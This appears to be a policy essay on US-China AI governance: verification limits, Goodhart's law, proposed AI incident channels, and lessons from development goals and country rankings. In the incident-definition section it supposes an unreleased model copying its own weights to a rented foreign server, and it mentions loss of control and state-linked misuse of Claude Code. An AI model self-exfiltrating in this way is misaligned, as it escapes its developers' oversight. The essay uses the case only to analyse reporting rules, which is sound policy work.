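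The Soviet Union provided an example of each effect in October 1957. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about missile production that outsiders could not check. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. A reliable count might have prevented some of this build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of a real achievement. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, sped it up, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

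Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. They also use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as an example of a state that was close to a leader and avoided a race by hiding its progress, but South Africa was never close to either superpower. In their summary, *information in risky technology races*, they warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

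For AI, much depends on how decisive the two governments think a small lead would be, and on what they disclose. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect states to see a race as more decisive when they anticipate rapid progress. If so, the recent speed of AI development strengthens the argument for secrecy. Barnett proposes that the United States and China share updates on what their AI systems can do. Those updates would reveal who is ahead, which raises the risk in these models. Proof that each side is below an agreed limit need not reveal who is ahead. The models also leave out binding safety agreements, which Armstrong and his co-authors mention as a possible way out of the race. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

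### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control something, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. This became known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as the claim that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target. This can happen whether or not people cheat.

The two households with the well show the difference. One family pumps 450 litres a day through its meter and keeps ten small goats, which drink from buckets. The rule counts each goat as eight litres, which is about what these goats drink. The family's total is therefore 530 litres, 30 over the limit.

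Suppose the family sells the ten goats and buys four from a larger breed that gives the same amount of milk. The family sincerely expects to save water, because under the rule, fewer goats means less water. But the new goats drink 20 litres each. Or suppose the family keeps the small goats and secretly runs a hose around the meter to get 40 litres, and the hose leaks another 10.

| What the family does | Litres on the slate | Litres leaving the well |
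|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 530 | 530 |
| Buys four large goats | 482 | 530 |
| Runs a hose around the meter | 490 | 540 |

A better meter would expose the hose but wouldn't fix the problem of the large goats, because every figure on the slate is honest and follows the rule. The households would have to agree on a new counting rule, and the family with the large goats might refuse.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which makes a similar division. Three need no bad intent. The measure may be only loosely related to the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The relationship may hold for ordinary values but fail at extreme ones. Or changing the measure may have no effect on the goal, as with the goats. The fourth is deliberate gaming by an adversary.

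The best reply to Goodhart's law is that the damage varies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. If no goat drinks more than ten litres, a family that works hard to lower its goat count will mostly save water, but if a few breeds drink 100, families that push the count down hard will tend to end up with those breeds. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this work to cases where the size of the gap depends on the goal, and finds that this dependence does not change the kind of effect as long as extreme values of both the gap and the goal are rare.

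An indicator with small and predictable errors can remain useful under some pressure. Rivalry makes such indicators harder to find, because a government seeking an advantage will look for the largest gap between what the agreement measures and what makes a state powerful. It may do so without breaking any rule.

### What sceptics think is different about AI

Missiles and warheads leave detectable signs. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, argues that algorithms are much harder to count and that it is harder still to discover everything a given algorithm can do. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) treats this as a reason to start talks early. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is more pessimistic and calls any agreement to limit military AI "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images could show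 the Soviet Union building missile silos, but they can't show what happens inside the buildings where people develop AI. Inspectors would need to read the code that a computer was actually running, and a determined government could disguise what the code was for.

Lin's argument is strongest against rules about how armed forces use AI, such as the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. It applies less directly to proposals to count chips or data centres, which are physical objects. It also makes the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model look severe for any rule about software, because an inspector who reads the code to check its purpose may learn enough to copy it.

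Civil and military uses are also harder to separate in AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both to some degree, and governments want to limit weapons without losing the civilian benefits. Sullivan writes that the line between a nuclear power station and a bomb is fairly clear, whereas the same AI model can support scientific research and help to kill people. One solution is to restrict both uses together. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check but severely disrupted civilian life. A low cap on all AI training would likewise make military limits easier to check, but it would sacrifice much of the civilian benefit.

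Finally, competing private companies lead AI development in the United States, so the American government would depend on them for many of the figures it declared to China. Those companies would have commercial reasons to resist disclosure, and negotiators would need more people to agree before they could promise anything. Yet private ownership could also make inspections safer. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a state risks less by admitting inspectors to civilian firms' sites, because inspectors are less likely to find military secrets there. That advantage would disappear at any data centre that also served the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

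## The case for sharing information without binding limits

Some specialists accept much of what the sceptics say about limits and still want Washington and Beijing to discuss AI in detail. The two governments could compare what they mean by key terms, exchange safety methods and warn each other of accidents, while each remained free to build what it liked. This helps where both sides would lose from a misunderstanding. It does little where one side could gain by secretly pressing ahead while the other holds back.

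### Safety work in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Each government would instead reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks would help each side make its systems safer and show it what precautions the other takes. An accident in one country can harm the other, so each gains from its rival's safety work. A government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will probably assume there are none, and may race harder.

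Advice on safety can also help a rival build stronger AI. Someone who learns how to test whether a model can design a pathogen may learn something about building a model that can. Sheehan would weigh each technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability, and argues that the United States should want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Officials would have to estimate these effects case by case, since nobody can measure them precisely. But sharing test methods avoids much of the danger in Armstrong and his co-authors' racing model, where the harm came from teams learning who was ahead.

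Sheehan doesn't ask either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they test for a certain risk, the Americans can't take their word for it, but a detailed conversation will often show whether the officials have thought seriously about the problem. It is only weak evidence of what Chinese companies do, because well-briefed officials can describe precautions that those companies ignore. Sheehan says the approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

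He also opposes bargaining, such as trading looser American chip controls for Chinese promises on safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) similarly recommends a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Excluding these subjects protects the talks from the wider dispute, but it also leaves each side with little to offer if the other loses interest.

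### Two glossaries

Experts have been working on the vocabulary for such talks since October 2019, when the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Participants realised early that without shared definitions they could not tell precisely what the other side thought about critical questions, according to a Brookings transcript (2025).

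The US and Chinese teams decided against writing a common dictionary. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions their governments' agencies had already published for six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains. The glossaries they published that August are parallel lists, one from each side. A year after the first Munich meeting, they turned to AI risks and proposed 20 terms, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

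Small differences in wording could decide what a promise covers. The Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), defines a weapon as a device for attack or defence and has a wider term, "weapons and equipment", that includes technology supporting combat. Software that recommends targets might fall under the wider term without being a weapon. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the work was about "understanding why we define things differently". Understanding those differences helps negotiators avoid signing a text that each side interprets differently, but two separate lists do not give governments a common category to count.

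Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in documents that governments, companies and legal scholars had written mainly for domestic audiences. They took 430 quotations from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was strong on the need for reliable systems and on telling users about the systems they deal with. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities and on testing, because the two countries test for different things. A Chinese state-linked institute classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American documents focused on whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon. Both governments could truthfully report that they test for chemical risks and still learn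 little from each other's results.

The overlap was weak on requiring developers to disclose information about their systems, which is a problem for a strategy of sharing information. The American half of the comparison is also dated, because the executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American quotations and the study relies heavily on an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and his co-authors recommend that the governments start with tests for abilities that matter to national security and with keeping powerful models away from non-state groups.

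People who have negotiated with China expect less from such talks than people in the unofficial dialogues do. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics. Both groups broadly thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress only on nuclear risk and on using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Kimmel, a former diplomat, found most of the respondents through professional connections, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

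### Two designs for an incident channel

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is the main example of sharing information without binding limits. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power.

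The case for sharing information without binding limits rests on the danger that a government will mistake an accident for an attack. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to judge what the other government was doing. In spring 2026, the United States nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of an AI error, according to CNN's military sources, whose account appears in TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*.

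Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, show what a channel for sharing information could look like. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) offers "provisional recommendations" for a narrow notification line. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a broader standing body. Karson Elmgren co-wrote both, so they are better read as two options than as opposing positions.

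| | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Technical facts about urgent incidents | Shared definitions, routine information, notification and reviews after incidents |
| Military AI | Civilian agencies run the line | Civilian and military subgroups, plus existing defence channels |
| Routine use | Regular exchanges outside emergencies | Regular meetings |
| What keeps it going | Voluntary use, with no enforceable commitments | Each side's practical or strategic interest in taking part |

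Elmgren and Koh would pair the US State Department and the US government's AI testing centre with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. But it might then be unclear whether the line could be used for a case like the Chinese vessel, which involved armed forces from the start. Godek and Elmgren's military subgroups would cover such a case, but they would also expose the dialogue to more disputes.

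The narrower design also excludes clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to a state. This is sensible, because governments would be unlikely to use a friendly technical line to accuse each other of espionage. But in the first minutes of an incident, nobody may know whether a state is behind it, so a government would have to decide how strongly it suspected a state before deciding whether to call.

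### What would count as an incident

Neither design works until both governments know when to use it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the governments have not settled which incidents call for a warning or what should happen after one, so one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

Elmgren and Koh suggest defining an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property in a way that "requires an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

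In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a flowchart with eight criteria. An official first asks whether AI helped to cause the event and whether existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses. Any one of three conditions then calls for an immediate international response, before anyone has confirmed harm: a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights have leaked, or a developer has lost control of a model. The paper bases this step on the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

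For other events, the official checks whether several small incidents share a cause and should count as one. The official then rates the harm on a five-level scale and asks whether containing it requires other countries' help. Harm at level four or five that spreads across borders calls for an international response. A near miss that exposes a weakness in other countries' systems leads to a milder alert.

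Gomez and her co-authors tried the flowchart on ten cases, most of them documented incidents. Five called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The team applied criteria it had designed itself, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Its more useful finding is that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts a leak of model weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A developer that detects a leak may never learn of the harm, and by the time anyone does, it may be too late to contain the model.

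Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model, and the model copies its own weights to a rented server in Guangzhou. Engineers notice six hours later, delete the copy and close the account. The incident causes no injuries or damage.

Suppose Washington uses the definition based on danger and Beijing uses the flowchart. The behaviour was unexpected and the event was discrete, but the engineers ended it themselves, so an American official can reasonably conclude that it required no large-scale response, and Washington sends no notice. Under the flowchart, AI caused the event, no exclusion applies, and both the leak of weights and the loss of control call for immediate escalation. Beijing would have reported the same event if a Chinese model had copied itself to Virginia. When a Chinese hosting company later finds traces of the American model, Beijing sees a reportable incident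 that Washington concealed.

The flowchart is not simply the stricter of the two, as two more cases show:

| Event | Elmgren and Koh's design | Gomez and colleagues' flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself abroad and engineers delete the copy | No notice | International response |
| An AI controller blacks out one province, with no effect or lessons abroad | Notice | No international response |
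| State-backed hackers use an AI model against infrastructure in several countries | Outside the channel | International response |

The last row resembles a real case in which, according to Gomez et al., a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. It is also the scenario in which the two governments would find it hardest to agree on what had happened.

### Unanswered calls

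During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that diplomatic messages were too slow. Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) suggests copying a 1971 agreement that covered nuclear accidents and advance warning of missile launches, though those events were easier to define than an AI incident. In 1987 the two countries added risk reduction centres that are open around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes these centres as a frequent model for an AI channel.

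China's record with crisis lines is worse. According to Elmgren and Koh, Washington and Beijing opened a hotline in 1998, but American calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries added a line in 2008, but arranging a call takes 48 hours' notice. Kimmel writes that when the American defence secretary tried to use it during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not connect him.

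The defence line has at least one reported success. In 2020 American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. China wanted to know whether an attack was coming, whereas in the other cases refusing to talk was a way to show anger or avoid an awkward conversation. A written alert would be less vulnerable to such refusals than a telephone call, because it can inform the other government even if nobody replies, but someone with authority still has to read and believe it.

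Godek and Elmgren are more encouraged by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The agreement did not prevent the Hainan collision. China cancelled its meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024. This history is good evidence that a modest dialogue can recover from a crisis, but it gives little reason to expect that the dialogue will be available during one.

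### Warnings that nobody has to send

Downs and his co-authors would probably object that a voluntary channel requires almost nothing, so both governments could comply fully while racing as fast as before. Supporters can accept this, because they don't offer the channel as a restraint. They can also reply that a firmer promise may achieve no more. In 2015 the two governments pledged not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Supporters face a harder problem if talks become a substitute for action. Kimmel notes that both governments may want something to announce, or a reason to delay binding rules.

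Under-reporting is a more practical worry, because a government that stays silent faces no penalty. It has good reason to send a warning when it fears its rival will otherwise blame it for an attack, but much less reason to disclose a dangerous failure that nobody else has noticed. The reports would therefore be a biased sample. A fall in their number could mean either safer AI or more secrecy, so the count would be a poor indicator even if individual warnings are valuable.

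A government may also not know what to report. Gomez and her co-authors note that developers are usually the only people who can see an incident in its early stages, and that they have the least incentive to report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. But American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones publicly disclosed detailed information about novel risks. Beijing may thus have better legal access to information about its companies' failures than Washington does, while outsiders can learn more about failures at American companies. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped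 in both countries, but they would start on the channel anyway because AI is advancing quickly.

Even an honest warning could backfire. A rival would learn from it that a company's safeguards have failed, and perhaps that the company's model is capable enough to get past them. The rival may also suspect a trick, since a government that had launched an attack could call it a malfunction to delay retaliation.

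An invented example shows how informative a warning might still be. Chinese engineers find an American AI model inside a power company's network, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to give notice of 90% of accidents and to disguise 20% of attacks with a false notice. If a notice arrives, the chance that the event was an accident rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If Washington were equally likely to send a notice in either case, Beijing would learn nothing from a notice.

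If no notice arrives, the chance of an attack rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. But suppose Washington uses a narrower definition of a reportable accident than Beijing realises, and gives notice of only half of all accidents. The correct figure is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, and Beijing is far too confident that it is under attack. Without a channel, its estimate would have stayed at 50%. Opening the line before the two governments agree on what to report could therefore make some accidents more dangerous.

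Routine information sharing is the best available response to the fear of deception. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. If officials regularly exchange notices about small failures, with technical details that the other side can sometimes check, each government can learn how often the other's notices are accurate and which events they omit. But a government planning one important lie could still send honest notices for years beforehand.

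## Do indicators change what governments do? Development goals and economic rankings

The incident channel requires the United States and China only to talk. Development goals require a little more, since governments agree on numerical targets and report their progress, but they face no penalty for falling short. Nearly every country has taken part over the past 25 years, so the goals are the largest test of whether shared indicators can change what governments do without enforcement.

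### How the goals work

The United Nations (UN) Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) followed from a declaration by world leaders in September 2000 and ran until 2015. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) replaced them and run until 2030. Each set has goals, targets and indicators. A goal is a broad aim, such as ensuring healthy lives. Each goal has targets, many of which have a value and a deadline. One SDG target is for every country to reduce deaths of children under five to no more than 25 per 1,000 live births by 2030. Its indicator is the under-five mortality rate. The target sets a threshold, but missing it does not trigger any consequence for the country.

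| | MDGs | SDGs |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 8 | 17 |
| Targets | 18 at first | 169 |
| Indicators | 48 at first | 234 |
| Who drew up the indicators | Experts from the UN Secretariat, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Government statisticians, with international agencies as observers |
| Who approved them | The same experts | The UN General Assembly, in 2017 |

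Only the SDG indicators are clearly jointly agreed. The experts adopted the MDG list by consensus among themselves, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Goals, targets and indicators* (2005). In August 2005 the American ambassador to the UN, John Bolton, complained that the MDGs were "solely a Secretariat product, which member states never formally adopted". According to Global Policy Forum, the United States had just angered dozens of governments by deleting the MDGs from the draft text for a summit. It later relented, The New York Times (2005) reported. According to a Brookings account, all the original targets came directly from the leaders' declaration. Even if that is right, the leaders approved commitments and left others to decide how to measure them.

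The UN General Assembly's *Work of the Statistical Commission pertaining to the 2030 Agenda* (2017), a resolution adopted without a vote, sets the rules for the SDG indicators. It calls the list "voluntary and country-led" and makes official national statistics the basis for reporting. If a country has no reliable figure, an international agency can estimate one, but it should consult the country before publishing. The Secretary-General compiles the results in a yearly report. Governments also present reviews of their own progress. By Lafortune and Sachs's count, 190 of the UN's 193 members have done so, but the United States has not.

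The system therefore depends mostly on declarations. Household surveys are the main outside check, in which interviewers ask families directly whether a child has been vaccinated or goes to school.

### Faster progress, but from when?

McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, measured how fast developing countries were improving before the MDGs, projected those trends forward and compared the projections with what happened. The differences varied widely:

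| Subject | Result by 2015, compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | 8.8–17.3 million lives saved |
| HIV/AIDS | 8.7 million lives saved |
| Tuberculosis | 3.1 million lives saved |
| Deaths of mothers | 0.4–0.6 million lives saved |
| Primary school | 111 million more people had completed it |
| Drinking water | 99 million fewer people had access |
| Hunger | 169 million more people were undernourished |

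The lives saved total between 21.0 million and 29.7 million. About two-thirds were in sub-Saharan Africa and only about a fifth in China and India, so the rise of those two countries does not explain the result. Economic growth is harder to rule out, but McArthur and Rasmussen argue that anyone who credits it has to explain why results for child deaths and drinking water differed so much under the same growth.

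The MDGs covered every subject in the table, so having an indicator was not enough. Health also gained new international institutions, private donors and large increases in public money in the same period, whereas McArthur and Rasmussen ask whether any institution was responsible for results on sanitation and hunger. The goals may have helped to attract the money for health, but these figures cannot show whether they did, and McArthur and Rasmussen say they did not test for cause. They also disclose that McArthur managed the UN project that advised on how to meet the MDGs. Their journal version (McArthur and Rasmussen 2018) updates the figures slightly.

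The timing of progress gives little evidence that the MDGs caused it. Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, looked for the year between 1992 and 2008 when each indicator's trend changed most clearly. An acceleration in 2000 or earlier cannot be an effect of the MDGs. Friedman ran the analysis four ways, for the poorest countries and for a broader group, with and without a few countries that had an outsized influence on the results. About half the indicators showed no change of pace, and about a third sped up before 2001. Progress on reducing deaths of children under five sped up before 2001 in all four analyses. Only progress on reducing the burden of debt payments consistently sped up in 2001 or later.

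The two studies can both be right. Suppose a country reduced child deaths by 1% a year from 1990 to 1996 and by 4% a year after that. Its average for 1990 to 2000 is 2.2%, so its later rate of 4% looks like an acceleration under the MDGs, although nothing changed in 2000. With a baseline of 1996 to 2001, the acceleration disappears. McArthur and Rasmussen used both baselines, which is why their estimate for children has a wide range. Even the low end is 8.8 million lives, so an early start probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Friedman also looked for changes across developing countries as a whole, and leaves open the possibility that the goals sped up progress in Africa, where McArthur and Rasmussen found most of the improvement.

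Friedman's explanation is that many MDG targets came from UN conferences in the 1990s, and that campaigns to meet them were already under way. This fits the steady pace of nearly all his control indicators, which the MDGs did not cover. Officials seem to have picked subjects that were already attracting effort, the same selection problem that Downs and his co-authors found in treaties. The MDGs may still have helped sustain that effort. Donors gave nearly five times as much for population programmes in 2009 as in 1999.

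### What the SDGs have changed

The SDGs have a better claim than the MDGs to be jointly agreed, but there is less evidence that they have changed policy. In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published a review of more than 3,000 studies of their political effects. They found that the goals had mostly changed how governments and organisations talk. Some governments had set up new offices or committees, but there was little sign that the goals had led governments to reallocate money or pass stricter laws. Governments tended to favour goals that matched policies they had already chosen. Paraguay adopted its development plan for 2030 a year before the SDGs existed and never merged the two. The review covers studies published up to April 2021, so it may have missed slower effects.

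The latest official count, in the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), covers the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend. Of these, 15% are on track or already met, 21% show moderate progress, 32% show marginal progress, 17% have stagnated and 15% are in a worse state than in 2015. The other 30 targets have too little data to score. This is a poor result, but it does not measure the goals' effect, because nobody knows how the world would have done without them. The period also included a pandemic, and aid from rich countries fell by a record 23% in 2025.

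Measurement has improved much more than the things it measures. The UN database covered 115 indicators in 2016 and 233 in 2026. Nearly 40% of the indicators had no internationally agreed method of calculation when governments adopted them. All of them now have one, but agreeing on the methods took years. AI negotiators would have much less time before the systems they wanted to measure changed.

The agreement on the goals did not last either. On 4 March 2025, when the General Assembly was voting on an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, an American delegate said that his country "rejects and denounces" the SDGs, according to the United Nations' *Education for Democracy, Agreement on Conservation of Marine Biological Diversity*. He called the goals a form of "soft global governance" at odds with American sovereignty. He also worried that the day's name might seem to endorse China's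 "Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence". The Assembly approved the day by 162 votes to 3. Later that year, in its *Explanation of vote* to the UN committee on disarmament, the United States rejected all references to the SDGs.

In 2025 the United States government objected to what the SDGs had come to represent, although the goals had never bound it to anything. It did not object to how statisticians counted child deaths or school places. Donald Trump was president then, and had also been president in July 2017, when the indicators passed without a vote. Sound definitions and passage without a vote can't protect an indicator from this kind of politics.

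### Pressure by comparison

The SDG reports mostly describe the world or whole regions, so a single government can easily ignore them. Rankings of countries put more pressure on governments. Kelley and Simmons (2020) argue in *Governance by Other Means* that international organisations use ratings and rankings as a form of social control, often where states would resist a formal rule. Each new edition of a ranking gives journalists, voters and investors a simple way to judge a government against its neighbours, and gives officials a reason to worry about their country's reputation. A country can improve its policies and still fall in the ranking if others improve faster.

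The best-known example is the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. The Bank asked lawyers, accountants and other specialists in each country how local rules would affect a standard firm, such as how many days it would need to register. It then combined the answers into a ranking of about 190 economies. Governments had not negotiated the definitions, so the index was not a jointly agreed indicator.

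*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed their business regulations in response to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, and that some reorganised parts of their civil service to do it. One reason may be that rankings can affect how investors see a country, as an experiment with American portfolio managers suggested. In India, for example, Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a goal of reaching the top 50, and several ministries worked on it for years. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

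The effect on businesses is less clear. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the times that the index recorded for procedures such as getting a construction permit with the times that firms reported in surveys, and found almost no relationship. The index described the law, but many firms dealt with officials who applied it differently or not at all. A government could therefore improve its ranking by rewriting rules that affected few firms in practice.

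Rankings also push every government in the same direction, so their value depends on what they reward. If two countries compete to make it easier to register a company, both probably end up with better rules. Rankings of AI models create the same kind of pressure, but they reward building more powerful models.

### When the number brings money

Vaccination provides the clearest evidence of gaming, because governments' reports can be checked against surveys. From 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child, relative to a baseline, who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi relied on the governments' own reports to count these children.

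*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared those reports with household surveys. Governments in the programme had reported 13.9 million additional children vaccinated, but the surveys pointed to about 7.4 million, which was still a large rise but only about half the reported one. Gavi had paid out about $290 million, when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million. Gavi audited the reports, mainly by comparing them with clinic records. This could catch mistakes in adding up, but it did not meet the definition of verification, because the records came from the same health service as the totals.

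Poor record-keeping could explain some of the gap. To look for signs of a motive, Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, used the measles vaccine as a comparison because Gavi's scheme did not pay for it. Poor record-keeping alone should have affected the figures for both vaccines. Across African countries, however, official figures moved further above the survey figures for the vaccine that earned money, with no similar change for measles.

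Sandefur and Glassman also found that governments can themselves be misled by false figures. When Kenya abolished primary school fees in 2003, it began paying schools for each pupil. Official enrolment figures then rose above those from household surveys. Schools had a reason to exaggerate, and the ministry depended on them for its numbers. The American government might likewise pass on false numbers in good faith if it reported its companies' AI figures to China.

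Indicators can distort policy even when governments report honestly. The MDGs set a target for primary schooling but none for finishing secondary school. Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues (2019), in *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, found that some governments improved primary schooling partly at the expense of secondary completion. This is an example of Goodhart's law that involves no false figures. The effect was strongest in undemocratic countries that publish little information, where citizens are less able to see what their government has neglected.

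### Who keeps the score?

The World Bank altered data in its own Doing Business ranking. It suspended the index in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities, and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's September 2021 report concerned the 2018 edition, which the Bank had prepared in 2017. China was going to fall from 78th to 85th, and Chinese officials had complained that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. Staff then changed China's data on starting a business, obtaining credit and paying taxes, which kept it in 78th place.

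The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time, and China's support mattered. WilmerHale concluded that the pressure to change the data came from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive. Georgieva disputed the findings, and the board of the IMF, which she led by then, kept her in her post. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank ended the index on 16 September 2021. The first edition of its replacement, *Business Ready* (2024), had no overall ranking, the feature that had put most pressure on governments.

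This case should worry anyone who wants a neutral body, like the third party that Coe and Vaynman suggest, to assess the United States and China. Any international organisation large enough for the job would probably need money or political support from the two countries it was assessing. Senior people at the Bank expected a bad result to cause trouble, and that was enough to lead to the changes. WilmerHale did not find that anyone in Beijing had ordered them.

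The damage was limited because little depended on China's exact position. If the figure had triggered a sanction or a right to inspect, China would have had more reason to press for a change, and its rivals would have had more reason to suspect one.

### When rivals write the list

Few states lose when a rival vaccinates its children or reduces tuberculosis, and they may even be a little safer. Development goals therefore avoid the main difficulty with AI, which is that a state that holds back may fall behind its rivals. The evidence that governments game indicators probably applies to AI too. It may even understate the danger, since governments inflated their vaccination figures for $20 a child and the stakes in AI are higher. The evidence of success is much less relevant. It suggests what indicators can do about a neglected shared problem, such as too little safety testing, but not whether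 they can restrain a government that wants to get ahead.

Trade is closer to rivalry, because one country's surplus means a deficit elsewhere. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States accused China of holding down its currency to sell more exports, while China blamed American overspending. In October 2010 the American Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, asked the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of major economies, to limit surpluses and deficits. Negotiators discussed a ceiling of 4% of national output. China and Germany, which both had large surpluses, opposed a numerical limit. The G20 agreed to look for indicators instead.

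Finance ministers settled the list of indicators in Paris in February 2011. It included public debt and deficits, private saving and debt, and the balance of trade together with income from investments and transfers abroad. The ministers dropped two proposed indicators because China objected. One was the real exchange rate, which measures a currency's value after allowing for differences in prices. The other was a country's reserves of foreign currency, which grow when its central bank buys foreign money to hold down the value of its own. In the final text, the ministers said only that they would take exchange rates and other policies into consideration.

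In April the ministers agreed on statistical methods for identifying large imbalances and stressed that the resulting guidelines were not targets. The IMF then examined seven economies in more depth, including the United States and China. Leaders responded in November with a list of promises, including China's promise of a more flexible exchange rate, but no country faced a penalty for breaking them.

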